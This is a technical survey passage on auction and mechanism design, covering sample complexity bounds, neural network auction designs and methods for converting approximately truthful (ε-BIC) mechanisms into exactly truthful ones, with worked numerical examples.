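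*Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019) gives upper and lower bounds on sample complexity that match up to logarithmic factors for the standard families of priors. In the table, $\alpha$ is the revenue loss the seller accepts, as a share of the best revenue in the first three rows and as an amount of money in the last.

| Bidders' values | Samples needed | Best earlier upper bound |
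|---|---|---|
| Regular: virtual values never fall | $n/\alpha^3$ | $n/\alpha^4$ |
| Monotone hazard rate: $f/(1-F)$ never falls | $n/\alpha^2$ | $n/\alpha^3$ |
| Between 1 and $H$ | $nH/\alpha^2$ | $nH/\alpha^3$ |
| Between 0 and 1 | $n/\alpha^2$ | $n/\alpha^3$ |

One algorithm achieves all four rates without taking the family as an input. It is designed to underestimate how often high values occur. If a share $q$ of $N$ samples is at least $v$, the algorithm lowers that share by about $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, and runs Myerson's auction for the resulting distribution. With 100 samples, a share of 10 per cent becomes about 7 per cent, and a single very high sample counts for almost nothing, so it does not lead the seller to set a high price.

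The lower bounds include a factor of $n$ because each bidder's distribution must be learned separately. In the hard examples, one bidder has a known value and wins by default. Each of the others has one of two similar distributions, which differ in whether that bidder should win when its value falls in a certain range. Such values occur with probability only about $1/n$, and samples from one bidder don't help identify another's distribution.

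*Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions* later extended the approach to sales with arbitrary rules about which bidders can win together. Its bound grows with $1/\alpha^2$, while the best previous bound grew with $1/\alpha^3$.

The payment identity also helps when bidders' values are correlated and the best auction has no simple formula. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) includes a design in which a neural network turns the bids into a priority for each bidder, and the bidder with the highest priority wins. The network's structure guarantees a monotone allocation. A second network supplies payments only during training. Afterwards, the correct payments are derived from the allocation.

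### Searching only among truthful mechanisms

With several items, the seller can choose a family of mechanisms that are all DSIC and look for the one that earns the most on her data. Posted-price mechanisms are the simplest such family. Bidders arrive in a fixed order and buy whatever they want from what is left, at prices that do not depend on their own reports.

The amount of data depends on how flexible the family is. If revenue lies between 0 and $R$ and the family has pseudo-dimension $d$, Morgenstern and Roughgarden need on the order of

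$$\left(\frac R\alpha\right)^2\left(d\,\ln\frac R\alpha+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

samples to come within $\alpha$ of the best member. Second-price auctions for $m$ separate items, with a minimum price for each bidder and item, have a pseudo-dimension of about $nm$ when values are additive. The requirement therefore grows with $1/\alpha^2$, compared with $1/\alpha^6$ in Gonczarowski and Weinberg's bound for nearly optimal BIC mechanisms.

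However, a simple format does not always need less data than a complicated one. *Sample Complexity of Posted Pricing for a Single Item* (2024) proves that a seller who wants to maximize revenue needs at least on the order of $n/\alpha^2$ samples to learn nearly optimal posted prices for $n$ bidders, the same rate as for Myerson's full auction when values lie between 0 and 1. If she instead wants the item to go to someone who values it highly, the number of samples need not grow with $n$.

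*Affine maximisers* are a richer family. The seller fixes a list of possible allocations $A_1,\dots,A_S$, a weight $w_i>0$ for each bidder and a bonus $\lambda_k$ for each allocation. The mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest score

$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(A_k)+\lambda_k.$$

Bidder $i$ pays $(B_i-C_i)/w_i$, where $B_i$ is the highest score available when bidder $i$'s own term is left out, and $C_i$ is the chosen allocation's score without that term. Each bidder therefore pays for how much they lower the rest of the score. Bidder $i$'s utility is then $(S_i-B_i)/w_i$, where $S_i$ is the full score of the chosen allocation, calculated with the bidder's true values. The bidder's report cannot change $B_i$, so the bidder wants the mechanism to maximise $S_i$, and an honest report makes it do so. Honest reporting is optimal for any weights and bonuses, so the seller can tune them freely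 on data. For example, a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5 is an affine maximiser with equal weights and a bonus of 0.5 for keeping the item.

Unlike affine maximisers, menus can represent every DSIC mechanism. In any such mechanism, each bidder in effect receives their favourite option from a menu that depends only on the others' reports. However, a mechanism built from menus may let two bidders choose the same item. Scaling down their shares afterwards would break truthfulness, because a bidder's report affects the rival's menu and therefore the rival's choice, which would then affect the bidder's own outcome through the scaling.

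*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solves this with a neural network that generates the menus. Training rewards revenue and penalises clashes. Afterwards, an optimisation program adjusts prices at a grid of bids so that every bidder prefers an option compatible with the others' choices. It leaves a safety margin at each grid point, large enough to cover any change in menus and utilities between grid points. This rules out clashes at every bid, so the auction is exactly DSIC.

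For two bidders and two items with independent, additive values, uniform between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues report these revenues:

| Auction | Revenue | Exactly DSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction for each item | 0.667 | Yes |
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | Yes |
| AMenuNet, a learned affine maximiser | 0.863 | Yes |
| GemNet | 0.878 | Yes |
| RegretNet, which only penalises gains from lying | 0.908 | No |

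Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) prove in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* that no DSIC auction can earn more than 0.892 in this setting. They attach a multiplier to every incentive constraint on a grid of types. Any multipliers that satisfy a balance condition give an upper limit on revenue, and they use a neural network to search for multipliers that make this limit low. The network's structure enforces the balance condition exactly, so even an imperfect search gives a valid limit. Refining the grid from 2 to 50 values per item lowered the limit from 1.186 to 0.892. GemNet is therefore within 1.8 per cent of the best possible DSIC revenue. With three bidders, the limit is 1.120 and GemNet earns 1.079.

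RegretNet's revenue of 0.908, calculated as if everyone were honest, exceeds the DSIC limit by about 0.016. That is about thirty times the estimated average gain from lying, 0.00054, although the real gain may be higher because the estimate comes from an imperfect search for good lies. Very small violations of truthfulness can thus make an auction look noticeably more profitable than any DSIC one.

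These networks train on as many draws as they need from a known distribution. A seller with limited data would earn less, but GemNet and AMenuNet would still be truthful.

Affine maximisers are poorly suited to some correlated bidders because a bidder's payment can never fall when a rival's value rises. Suppose two bidders' values always add up to 1. The best auction charges the winner 1 minus the rival's value, so the payment falls as the rival's value rises. Sun and colleagues add a learned charge that can fall in this way. To restore individual rationality, they let any bidder whose utility would be negative withdraw, with no items and no payment. A utility of $u$ becomes $\max(u,0)$, and the report that maximised $u$ still maximises it, so the auction stays DSIC. In a test with two bidders, two items and strongly negatively correlated values, revenue was 0.826 with the extra charge and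 withdrawals, compared with 0.748 for an ordinary learned affine maximiser.

### What dominant strategies cost

A seller who insists on DSIC gives up whatever extra revenue BIC would allow. In Yao's two-item example with values of 1 and 2, the best revenue is 25/8 under DSIC and 51/16 under BIC. Selling the items separately earns 3, and selling them only as a bundle earns 45/16.

The two optimal auctions differ in two situations. If both bidders value the same item, and only that item, at 2, the BIC auction sells each of them a half chance of both items for 1.50, while the DSIC auction sells each a half chance of the item they value more for 1.00. The BIC auction earns 1 more in this situation, which occurs one time in eight. If a bidder with values (2, 2) meets a rival who values only one item at 2, the BIC auction charges the first bidder 3.75 instead of 4. It earns 0.25 less in this situation,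 which occurs one time in four. On average, the BIC auction earns $1/8-1/16=1/16$ more, or 2 per cent.

Yao's formulas cover any number of bidders, any two values and any probability of the higher one, provided all the values are independent and identically distributed. In all these cases, the gap is at most about 2 per cent of DSIC revenue, and it is zero exactly when selling the items separately is optimal. The gap also occurs with continuous values, approaching the same 2 per cent as $a$ grows when values are uniform over the two intervals $[a,a+1]$ and $[2a,2a+1]$.

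For more items and other distributions, the known guarantees are much weaker. When values are independent and add up across items, *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* shows that the best BIC revenue is at most nine times the best DSIC revenue. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018) lowers the factor to eight, using the better of two DSIC auctions. One sells each item separately by Myerson's method, and the other charges bidders a fee to enter second-price auctions. For bidders who each want only one item, posted prices earn at least 1/24 of the best BIC revenue. *Simple Mechanisms for Subadditive Buyers via Duality* (2016) extends the constant-fraction guarantee to bidders whose value for a bundle is the highest of several additive valuations.

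A guarantee of one eighth is weak for a seller, but it is a worst-case bound and gives little indication of the typical loss. In the uniform example with two bidders and two items, GemNet earns at most 1.8 per cent less than the best DSIC auction. The limit of 0.892 does not apply to BIC auctions, which might earn more.

### A few well-separated types

If bidders have finitely many possible types and the seller knows what they are, she can keep a learned BIC mechanism and remove the incentive to lie. Like Nissim and colleagues with their differentially private mechanisms, she collects the reports and then, with a small probability $w$, runs a different mechanism in which every lie strictly hurts. Suppose a lie gains at most $\eta$ in the learned mechanism and costs at least $\mu$ in the other. Honesty is optimal if

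$$(1-w)\,\eta\le w\,\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{\eta}{\eta+\mu}$$

is enough.

In the two-bidder auction with a fee of $2-\hat p$, the seller can pick one bidder at random and draw a price uniformly between 1 and 2. The chosen bidder buys the item if their report is at least the price. If chosen, a high type gains 0.5 on average by reporting 2 and nothing by reporting 1, while a low type who reports 2 pays 1.5 on average for an item worth 1. Each bidder is chosen half the time, so either lie lowers a bidder's expected payoff by 0.25.

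With 1,000 past values, a bidder can gain up to 0.043 by misreporting in the fee auction, and the seller needs $w\approx15$ per cent to cancel that gain. With 100,000 values, $w\approx1.7$ per cent is enough. The repaired auction is exactly BIC in at least 95 per cent of data sets. It is also interim IR in those data sets, because a high type can always get a payoff of 0 by reporting 1, and reporting truthfully is now at least as good.

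When $p=0.5$, the random price earns 0.75 on average instead of about 1.5, so the repair costs about 0.11 per auction with 1,000 values and 0.013 with 100,000. With 1,000 values, lowering the fee by 0.043 would cost less, about 0.043. But mixing spares the seller from working out which constraints bind or how to loosen them.

In Yao's optimal BIC auction, a bidder can gain $|q_1-q_2|/4$ by misreporting, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that a rival values the first and second items at 2. The seller can remove this incentive by sometimes running a different sale, which offers both items to a random bidder, each at its own random price between 1 and 2. In that sale, every lie about an item loses the bidder at least 0.25 on average. Running it 2 per cent of the time makes the auction exactly BIC as long as $q_1$ and $q_2$ differ by no more than about 0.02. At $q_1=q_2=0.5$, revenue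 falls from 3.188 to 3.154, still above the 3.125 of the best DSIC auction. About 90,000 past values per item are enough to estimate both probabilities to within 0.005 with 95 per cent confidence.

Differential privacy limits how much an agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report, so Nissim and colleagues' repaired mechanisms are DSIC. For a learned mechanism, the limit holds only on average over rivals' reports and with high probability over the sampled data. The repaired mechanism is therefore only BIC, and even that guarantee can fail if the data set is unlucky.

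The repair needs far more data when types are close together. In the fee example, a bidder who misstates a value by $g$ loses only $g^2/4$ on average, because the lie matters only if the random price falls between the true and reported values, and even then the loss is small. For types 0.1 apart, the average loss is 0.0025, a hundredth of the earlier figure. Since the limit on the misreport gain shrinks with the square root of the sample size, keeping $w$ at 1.7 per cent would take ten thousand times as much data, or about a billion values.

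A cleverer punishment would not avoid this. Take any truthful sale of one item, and let $x(t)$ be type $t$'s chance of getting it. The cost to type $t$ of reporting $t+g$ and the cost to type $t+g$ of reporting $t$ add up to

$$g\,\big[x(t+g)-x(t)\big].$$

If types cover a range of length 1, there are $1/g$ neighbouring pairs. The losses from both lies in every pair total at most $g$, because $x$ cannot rise by more than 1 overall. At least one pair therefore has losses that sum to at most $g^2$, so one of its two lies loses the bidder at most $g^2/2$. A uniform random price that is always offered to the same bidder reaches this limit.

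On a continuum of types, $g$ can be arbitrarily small and the repair fails. This happens in the earlier auction, where the winner pays half their own report, if the chance that the rival's value is below $r$ is really $r^{1.01}$. For a very small overstatement, the gain is proportional to its size, while the expected punishment is proportional to its square, so some small lie remains profitable for any $w$ below 1. Even if the seller replaced half of all auctions with random prices, a bidder would do best to overstate their value by about a third of a per cent.

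## Turning an ε-BIC mechanism into an exactly BIC one

The price discount that makes a learned mechanism exactly truthful for one bidder fails with several, because each bidder's choices affect which report is best for the others. In the two-bidder auction with a fee, suppose each value is equally likely to be 1 or 2. At a fee of 1.6, a bidder with value 2 and an honest rival loses 0.1 on average by reporting 2 and earns 0 by reporting 1. If the seller therefore enters a report of 1 for every bidder with value 2, each bidder's rival always reports 1, and a bidder with value 2 would win for certain and earn 0.4 by reporting 2. Reporting 2 is now better because the rival's reports no longer follow the prior.

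To make the mechanism exactly BIC, the seller has to replace bidders' reports with ones they prefer, without changing how often each report occurs. *Replica–surrogate matching* does this. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2020) credits the idea to Jason Hartline and colleagues, who wanted to maximise the bidders' total value. Daskalakis and Weinberg later applied it to revenue.

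### Finding each bidder a substitute

The seller starts from an ε-BIC mechanism and cuts all its prices by a small share $s$. She then does the following for each bidder:

1. Draw $\ell-1$ types from the bidder's true distribution and place the bidder's reported type among them at random. These $\ell$ types are the *replicas*.
2. Draw $\ell$ more types from the same distribution. These are the *surrogates*.
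3. For each replica $t$ and surrogate $r$, calculate the weight $W_i(t,r)$, which is the interim utility that type $t$ would get by reporting $r$ at the discounted prices.
4. Pair replicas with surrogates so that the total weight is as high as possible, leaving out pairs with negative weight. Charge each paired replica the amount by which its presence lowers the total weight of the others' pairs.
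5. Assign the leftover surrogates to the leftover replicas at random.

Finally, the seller runs the discounted mechanism on the bidders' surrogates instead of their reports. A bidder paired with a surrogate in step 4 gets that surrogate's outcome and pays its discounted price plus the matching price. A bidder with a leftover surrogate gets and pays nothing, but the surrogate still takes part in the mechanism.

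Take Makur and colleagues' example, in which the first bidder wins for 1.5 by reporting 2, or for 1 by reporting 1 if the second bidder also reports 1. Suppose the second bidder has value 1 with probability 0.6, so that a first bidder with value 2 gains 0.1 by lying. A 10 per cent discount gives these weights:

| First bidder's value | Surrogate with value 2 | Surrogate with value 1 |
|---|---|---|
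| 2 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.06 |

Suppose there are four replicas, two with each value, and four surrogates split the same way. The best matching pairs every replica with a surrogate of its own value. A surrogate with value 2 costs nothing, while a surrogate with value 1 costs 0.01, because that is what a replica with value 2 would gain by switching to it. An honest bidder with value 2 therefore earns 0.65. If he reports 1, three replicas compete for the two surrogates with value 1, and the price rises to 0.06. He then earns 0.60 if he gets one of them and nothing otherwise.

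### Why honesty is optimal

If a bidder is honest, their type and the other replicas are independent draws from the same distribution. The result is therefore the same as if the seller completed the matching first and then picked a replica at random to be the bidder. Each surrogate is matched to exactly one replica, so this is equivalent to picking a surrogate at random, and the surrogates are draws from the prior. The rivals therefore face the same distribution that the seller used to calculate their weights.

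The weight of a pair is thus what the surrogate is worth to the bidder. The matching prices make honesty optimal for the same reason as in an affine maximiser. The bidder's payoff is the total weight of the matching minus the total that the other replicas could achieve alone. This payoff is never negative, so the new mechanism is also interim IR. The mechanism is BIC but not DSIC in general, because the weights are correct only if the rivals are honest.

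By this argument, the new mechanism is exactly BIC even if the original is not ε-BIC and bidders could gain a lot by lying in it. The size of $\varepsilon$ affects only revenue.

### How much revenue survives

Let $U_i(t,r)$ be the interim utility at the original prices and $P_i(r)$ the expected payment after a report of $r$. The discount returns a share $s$ of the payment, so

$$W_i(t,r)=U_i(t,r)+s\,P_i(r).$$

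With enough draws, almost every replica could have a surrogate of its own type. The best matching has at least as much total weight as that one. Writing $r$ for the surrogate that replica $t$ actually gets, and averaging over replicas,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(t,t)+s\,P_i(t)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(t,r)+s\,P_i(r)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(t,t)+\varepsilon+s\,P_i(r)\big].$$

The second inequality holds because the original mechanism is ε-BIC. It also covers leftover replicas, who get and pay nothing, because honest types never expected a loss in the original mechanism. Cancelling the common term shows that the average payment, before the discount, falls by at most $\varepsilon/s$ per bidder. Matching prices only add revenue, so

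$$\text{new revenue}\;\ge\;(1-s)\left(\mathrm{Rev}-\frac{n\varepsilon}{s}\right),$$

where Rev is the original revenue under honest reporting. The trade-off in choosing $s$ is the same as for a single bidder.

In the usual setting with $n$ bidders, $m$ items, values up to $H$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, an honest bidder pays at most $mLH$ on average. Setting $s=\sqrt{\varepsilon/(mLH)}$ then limits the total loss to

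$$2n\sqrt{mLH\varepsilon}.$$

Applying the transformation to the highest-revenue ε-BIC mechanism shows that it earns at most this amount more than the highest-revenue BIC mechanism. Gonczarowski and Weinberg take the bound from a 2015 paper by Rubinstein and Weinberg and use it without running the transformation. Substituting $\varepsilon=8mLg$ into the bound gives the square-root term in their revenue guarantee.

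For two bidders and two items with additive values up to 1, the bound is 0.57 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 0.057 at $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The items are worth at most 2 in total, so $\varepsilon$ must be very small for the bound to be useful.

### Why estimated weights are not good enough

Each weight is an average over all combinations of the rivals' types. With ten bidders who have 100 possible types each, there are $10^{18}$ combinations, so the seller can't calculate the weights exactly in practice even if she knows the prior. She could estimate them by drawing rivals' types at random, but then the mechanism is no longer exactly truthful.

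Cai and colleagues show why with one replica and one surrogate. The seller averages the replica's utility over a number of draws and makes the match if the average is positive. Suppose there are 100 draws, and one type gets a utility of 1 from the surrogate with probability 0.01 and about −0.00505 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.005. With probability 37 per cent, none of the draws gives 1, the estimate is negative, and this type gets nothing. Another type always gets 0.005 from the surrogate, so the seller always makes the match. The two types have the same expected utility from the surrogate but different chances of getting it.

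With equal values, suitable prices could still make both types indifferent between their reports. But suppose the second type's utility is 0.004. The seller must then charge the second type at least 0.00183 more than the first to stop the first from claiming to be the second, but at most 0.00146 more to stop the second from claiming to be the first. No prices satisfy both conditions. More draws fix the problem in this example, but it returns if the high utility is rarer.

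### Choosing a surrogate without estimating its value

The seller can avoid this problem because she only needs to choose a surrogate with the right probability, and she can do that without learning the weights. A *Bernoulli factory* is a procedure that flips a coin with an unknown probability $p$ of heads and uses the results to output heads with probability exactly $f(p)$, for a chosen function $f$. For example, if $f(p)=p^2$, the procedure flips the coin twice and outputs heads if both flips are heads.

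A more useful example is $f(p)=e^{p-1}$. Draw a whole number $K$ from the Poisson distribution with mean 1, flip the coin $K$ times, and report heads if every flip is heads. The chance of this is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}\,p^k=e^{p-1}.$$

The procedure uses one flip on average and involves no estimate of $p$.

We can turn utilities into coin flips by rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1. We draw the rivals' types once, compute the resulting rescaled utility $z$, and flip a coin that lands heads with probability $z$. Averaged over the rivals' types, the probability of heads is exactly the rescaled weight.

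Doubling a coin's probability $p$ is hard when $p$ is close to 1/2, as Dughmi and colleagues explain in their work on Bernoulli factories. If $p$ is exactly 1/2, the new coin must always land heads, but if $p$ is slightly smaller, it must sometimes land tails. Any short run of flips is about equally likely in both cases, so the number of flips needed grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1/2. Discontinuous functions are impossible to implement in general, which rules out choosing the exact maximum of several unknown weights.

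Dughmi and colleagues instead use a soft maximum, which picks option $k$, with weight $w_k$, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda w_k}$. If two options have weights 0.50 and 0.45 and $\lambda=100$, it picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time. For each option, the seller builds a coin that lands heads with probability $e^{\lambda(w_k-1)}$. She repeatedly picks a coin at random and flips it until one lands heads, then chooses that coin's option. In each round, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its coin's probability of heads, so the final choice has exactly the soft maximum's distribution.

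This simple race is slow because all the coins may have tiny probabilities. In the example, it takes about $10^{24}$ draws on average. A faster version by Dughmi and colleagues needs on the order of $\lambda^4k^2\log(\lambda k)$ draws for $k$ options, which is about two billion here, ignoring constants.

The soft maximum does not sacrifice truthfulness. Its probabilities $z_k$ are the ones that maximise

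$$\sum_k z_k w_k-\frac1\lambda\sum_k z_k\ln z_k.$$

If the seller charges the bidder $\frac1\lambda\sum_k z_k\ln z_k$, this expression equals the bidder's payoff, and an honest report makes the seller maximise it. The charge is negative, so the seller pays the bidder, but she can add a constant to it without affecting incentives.

She doesn't know the probabilities $z_k$, so she can't calculate the charge directly. Instead she draws a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and makes the choice twice, once with the bidder's weights and once with those weights multiplied by $a$. The bidder gets the first choice and pays the difference in utility between the two choices, calculated for a single draw of the rivals' types. On average this payment equals the correct charge plus a constant. The method is a randomised version of the payment identity for types that are single numbers.

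When there are many replicas, the seller assigns them one at a time and adds a surcharge to surrogates that earlier replicas have often taken. The surcharge does not depend on the current replica's report, so reporting truthfully remains optimal.

### From total value to revenue

Dughmi and colleagues wanted to preserve the bidders' total value, so their weights leave out the original payments and are never negative. Every replica gets a surrogate, which can destroy revenue. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a single bidder almost always values an item at 1 and very rarely at 0, and the original mechanism sells it for 1. Suppose the low value has probability 0.0001 and there are 100 surrogates. Every surrogate then has value 1 with probability 99 per cent, in which case the bidder gets the item whatever he reports. A bidder with value 0 cannot pay a positive amount on average. A bidder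 with value 1 could report 0 and get the item for nothing 99 per cent of the time, so the seller can charge him at most 0.01.

Cai and colleagues add an empty surrogate, worth 0, beside each real one and include both in the soft maximum. A bidder then rarely receives a surrogate with a clearly negative weight, and a small subsidy covers any remaining expected loss. The resulting mechanism is exactly BIC and interim IR. If bidders' values for outcomes lie between 0 and 1, its revenue is lower than the original mechanism's by at most $O(n\sqrt\varepsilon)$. The number of draws and the computing time per auction are now polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the total number of types, rather than in the number of combinations of types.

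The seller must be able to exclude any bidder without changing the others' outcomes. She can do this in an auction by leaving an item unsold, but not when deciding whether to build a bridge for everyone.

The seller needs only samples from the true prior. She can use them to estimate the prior, design a mechanism for the estimate, and draw the surrogates from the estimate and the replicas from the true prior. When bidders report truthfully, their surrogates follow the estimate exactly, so the mechanism runs on the distribution she designed it for. A poor estimate reduces revenue, but the auction is still exactly BIC under the true prior.

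### Fresh samples and the impossibility results

This is consistent with the earlier result that a seller who must be certain of truthfulness can use only DSIC mechanisms, because that result concerns a seller who collects data, fixes the rules and then faces bidders. Cai and colleagues' seller draws fresh types from the true prior during the auction, and honesty is optimal on average over those draws. The draws adapt the auction to the prior without changing its written rules.

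The first bidder's auction shows what the averaging hides. Suppose the second bidder's matching has just two replicas and two surrogates, again with a 10 per cent discount. If the extra replica has value 1, an honest second bidder's surrogate has value 1 with probability 0.504. If it has value 2, the probability is 0.744. The average is 0.6, as the first bidder's weights require:

$$0.6\times0.504+0.4\times0.744=0.6.$$

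If the first bidder had value 2 and learned that the extra replica also had value 2, he would value a surrogate of type 1 at 0.82 instead of 0.66. He could then gain by reporting 1 if his own matching had many replicas.

A seller could use old records as replicas if they are independent draws from the prior and the bidders do not know them, but she would need new records for each auction. If she fixed the replicas once and published them, the bidders would face a single mechanism learned from data, and the earlier limits would apply. Fu and colleagues' bets on a sampled pair of values have the same weakness, although it affects individual rationality rather than truthfulness.

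### When nobody can opt out

If the seller cannot leave a bidder out, samples may not be enough. Cai and colleagues prove this with one buyer who almost always has a common type, $H$. The buyer has each of two rare types, $A$ and $B$, with a small probability $\sigma$. The designer knows long lists of candidates for $A$ and $B$ but not which are real.

In the original mechanism, type $H$ pays 1 for an outcome worth 1 to it. Types $A$ and $B$ each get a special outcome for free, but each values only the other's outcome, which is worth $\varepsilon$ to it. The mechanism is therefore ε-BIC and earns $1-2\sigma$. Anyone who reports a false candidate gets $H$'s outcome and pays 1. The designer does not know the possible outcomes and can discover them only by entering types into this mechanism.

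Suppose the designer uses at most $N$ samples and queries. If the rare types are rare enough and the lists long enough, then when $A$ reports, the designer fails to find $B$'s outcome with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The rest of the proof uses the incentive constraints:

1. If $A$ could easily get its own outcome and $B$ could easily get its own, each would prefer to imitate the other. Adding the two constraints shows that at least one of them, say $B$, gets its own outcome no more often than $A$ gets $B$'s outcome, which is at most $\delta$ of the time.
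2. Type $B$ also gets $A$'s outcome at most $\delta$ of the time, so it must get $H$'s outcome with probability at least $1-2\delta$.
3. Type $B$ can pay almost nothing, because its outcomes are worth almost nothing to it.
4. Type $H$ can imitate $B$ and get its favourite outcome almost for free, so the designer can charge $H$ at most about $2\delta$.

With $N=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, revenue falls from almost 1 to about 0.02 if each rare type has probability below 0.000005 and each list has at least 200,000 candidates. If the buyer could opt out, the designer could give the rare types nothing and keep charging $H$. The proof also depends on the designer not knowing the outcomes. It limits what transformations can achieve when they treat the original mechanism as a black box, but does not rule out a profitable BIC mechanism.

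Cai and colleagues' method works for any set of outcomes if the designer knows the prior. They use each possible type once as a replica and once as a surrogate, and split the matches according to the types' true probabilities. They estimate the weights by sampling, which leaves a small gain from lying. They cancel this gain by occasionally running a mechanism in which every lie that could matter makes the bidder strictly worse off, as in the repair for well-separated types. The revenue loss is of order $nT\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the largest number of types any bidder can have. Ignoring constants, this improves on $n\sqrt\varepsilon$ when $T$ is below $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is 100 types when $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

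### Keeping the bidders' total value

Matching can leave a bidder without an item or give it to someone who values it less. Conitzer, Feng, Parkes and Sodomka avoid this in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*. For each bidder they draw a graph with one node per type and an arrow from $t$ to $t'$ if $t$ likes the outcome and payment of $t'$ at least as much as its own. They then repeat two steps:

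1. If the arrows form a loop in which some type strictly gains, give each type in the loop the outcome and payment of the next one. If the types have different probabilities, swap only a matching fraction of each.
2. When no such loop remains, take a type that still prefers another's deal but whose own deal no other type strictly prefers. Lower its payment, and lower the payments of all types with a path of arrows to it by the same amount, until its gain disappears or a new arrow forms.

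Neither step reduces the bidders' total value. The resulting mechanism is exactly BIC, and revenue falls by at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of types, summed over bidders. Each outcome also occurs as often as before, which helps a seller who has to plan storage or delivery.

This can lose much less revenue than replica–surrogate matching. Suppose a buyer has 100 equally likely types. Ninety-nine of them value outcome 1 at 1 and buy it at that price. The last type values outcome 2 at 10 and pays 10 for it. It values outcome 1 at 1.01, so it would gain 0.01 by switching. Lowering the price of outcome 2 by 0.01 removes that gain and reduces expected revenue by only 0.0001. Conitzer and colleagues show that replica–surrogate matching loses at least about twelve times as much here, because its discount applies to every type.

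They also prove that the dependence on the number of types is unavoidable if total value must not fall. In their example, each type $j$ from 1 to $M$ is equally likely. Type $j$ gets outcome $j$ and pays its full value of $j\varepsilon$, but it also values outcome $j-1$ at $j\varepsilon$. Each type above 1 would therefore gain $\varepsilon$ by switching to the cheaper outcome. The proof assumes that changing any type's outcome would lower total value, which is not quite true, because each type above 1 values two outcomes equally. Giving all of these types the lower-numbered outcome, at prices that make the mechanism exactly BIC, lowers average revenue by only $\varepsilon/M$.

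The example is repaired if type $j$ values outcome $j-1$ very slightly less than outcome $j$, because the original assignment is then the only one that maximises total value. Each type's price can be only slightly higher than the price for the type below it. Type 1 pays at most $\varepsilon$, so everyone pays about $\varepsilon$, and the average loss is close to $(M-1)\varepsilon/2$. With 100 types and $\varepsilon=0.01$, revenue falls from 0.505 to about 0.01. Letting the buyer choose from the original menu instead would earn 0.495 and reduce total value only by the tiny differences between outcomes. The loss therefore comes from requiring that total value not fall at all.

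The method requires the interim outcomes and payments exactly, so it does not help a seller who has only samples. Conitzer and colleagues leave a sample-based version open. They also identify three cases in which revenue loss cannot be kept small:

- The target is a DSIC mechanism instead of a BIC one.
- A bidder's value depends on the other bidders' types.
- The original guarantee limits only the average gain over a bidder's own types, the types are not equally likely, and total value must not fall.

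They do not settle the case in which bidders know their own values but those values are correlated.

### Many items

The number of draws that replica–surrogate matching needs grows exponentially with the number of items. The revenue argument requires that almost every replica could be matched to a surrogate of its own type. To ensure this, the standard proof uses more than $T/\varepsilon^2$ replicas per bidder, where $T$ is the number of types a bidder can have. With ten items and ten possible values for each, $T=10^{10}$, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ requires more than $10^{14}$ replicas per bidder in every auction. Gonczarowski and Weinberg can learn an ε-BIC mechanism from polynomially many samples, but making it exactly BIC this way would take exponentially many more.

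Their main open problem is whether a seller can make a given ε-BIC auction for independent values exactly BIC with polynomially many samples and a revenue loss polynomial in $\varepsilon$, the number of bidders and items, and $H$. The question is open even for additive values. One known exception is when each bidder's item values are independent draws from the same distribution. The items are then interchangeable, and Daskalakis and Weinberg use this symmetry to reduce the number of samples to a polynomial.

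Independence may help, since it makes the prior much easier to learn. However, Cai and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos that a black-box transformation that preserves total value may have to query the original procedure exponentially often, even with one additive buyer and independent items. This bound is on queries, and a seller can run her own mechanism as often as she likes without collecting data. With one buyer, the price discount needs no samples. Cai and colleagues leave open whether a similar lower bound holds for samples.

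Later work has produced exactly BIC mechanisms in special cases, but has not solved the general problem. *Settling the Competition Complexity of Additive Buyers over Independent Items* (2024) constructs an auction for at least two items and at least as many bidders as items, with all values drawn independently from one particular known distribution. The intended prices were not BIC, but the allocation had enough structure to allow adjusting them by hand. The paper compares this step to a specialised transformation from ε-BIC to BIC.

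Shi and colleagues learn exactly BIC mechanisms from samples for trade between one buyer and one seller. If values and costs lie between 0 and $h$ and their distributions are regular, then about $h^2/\alpha^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to come within $\alpha$ of the best achievable gains from trade. In this setting, each participant's type is a single number, so the result does not settle the case of many items.

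## Measuring the incentive to lie from samples

Once a seller has settled on a mechanism, she can measure how much bidders would gain by lying in it. She can compute any bidder's utility from the rules, but she knows the rivals' distribution only through samples. The quantity she wants is the largest misreport gain,

$$\gamma=\max_{i,\,t,\,r}\ \mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim D_{-i}}\big[u_i(t;\,r,t_{-i})-u_i(t;\,t,t_{-i})\big],$$

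which is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the mechanism is ε-BIC.

Balcan and colleagues estimate it directly. For each bidder they take $N$ sampled profiles of the rivals' types. They then choose a finite grid $\mathcal G$ of types, average the gain over the samples for every pair of a true type and a report on the grid, and keep the largest average:

$$\hat\gamma=\max_i\ \max_{t,\,r\in\mathcal G}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\Big[u_i\big(t;\,r,t_{-i}^{(j)}\big)-u_i\big(t;\,t,t_{-i}^{(j)}\big)\Big].$$

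This requires the bidders' types to be independent, so that the same sample of rivals' types can be used whatever the bidder's true type is. For correlated bidders, they estimate the ex-ante version, which also averages over the bidder's own type.

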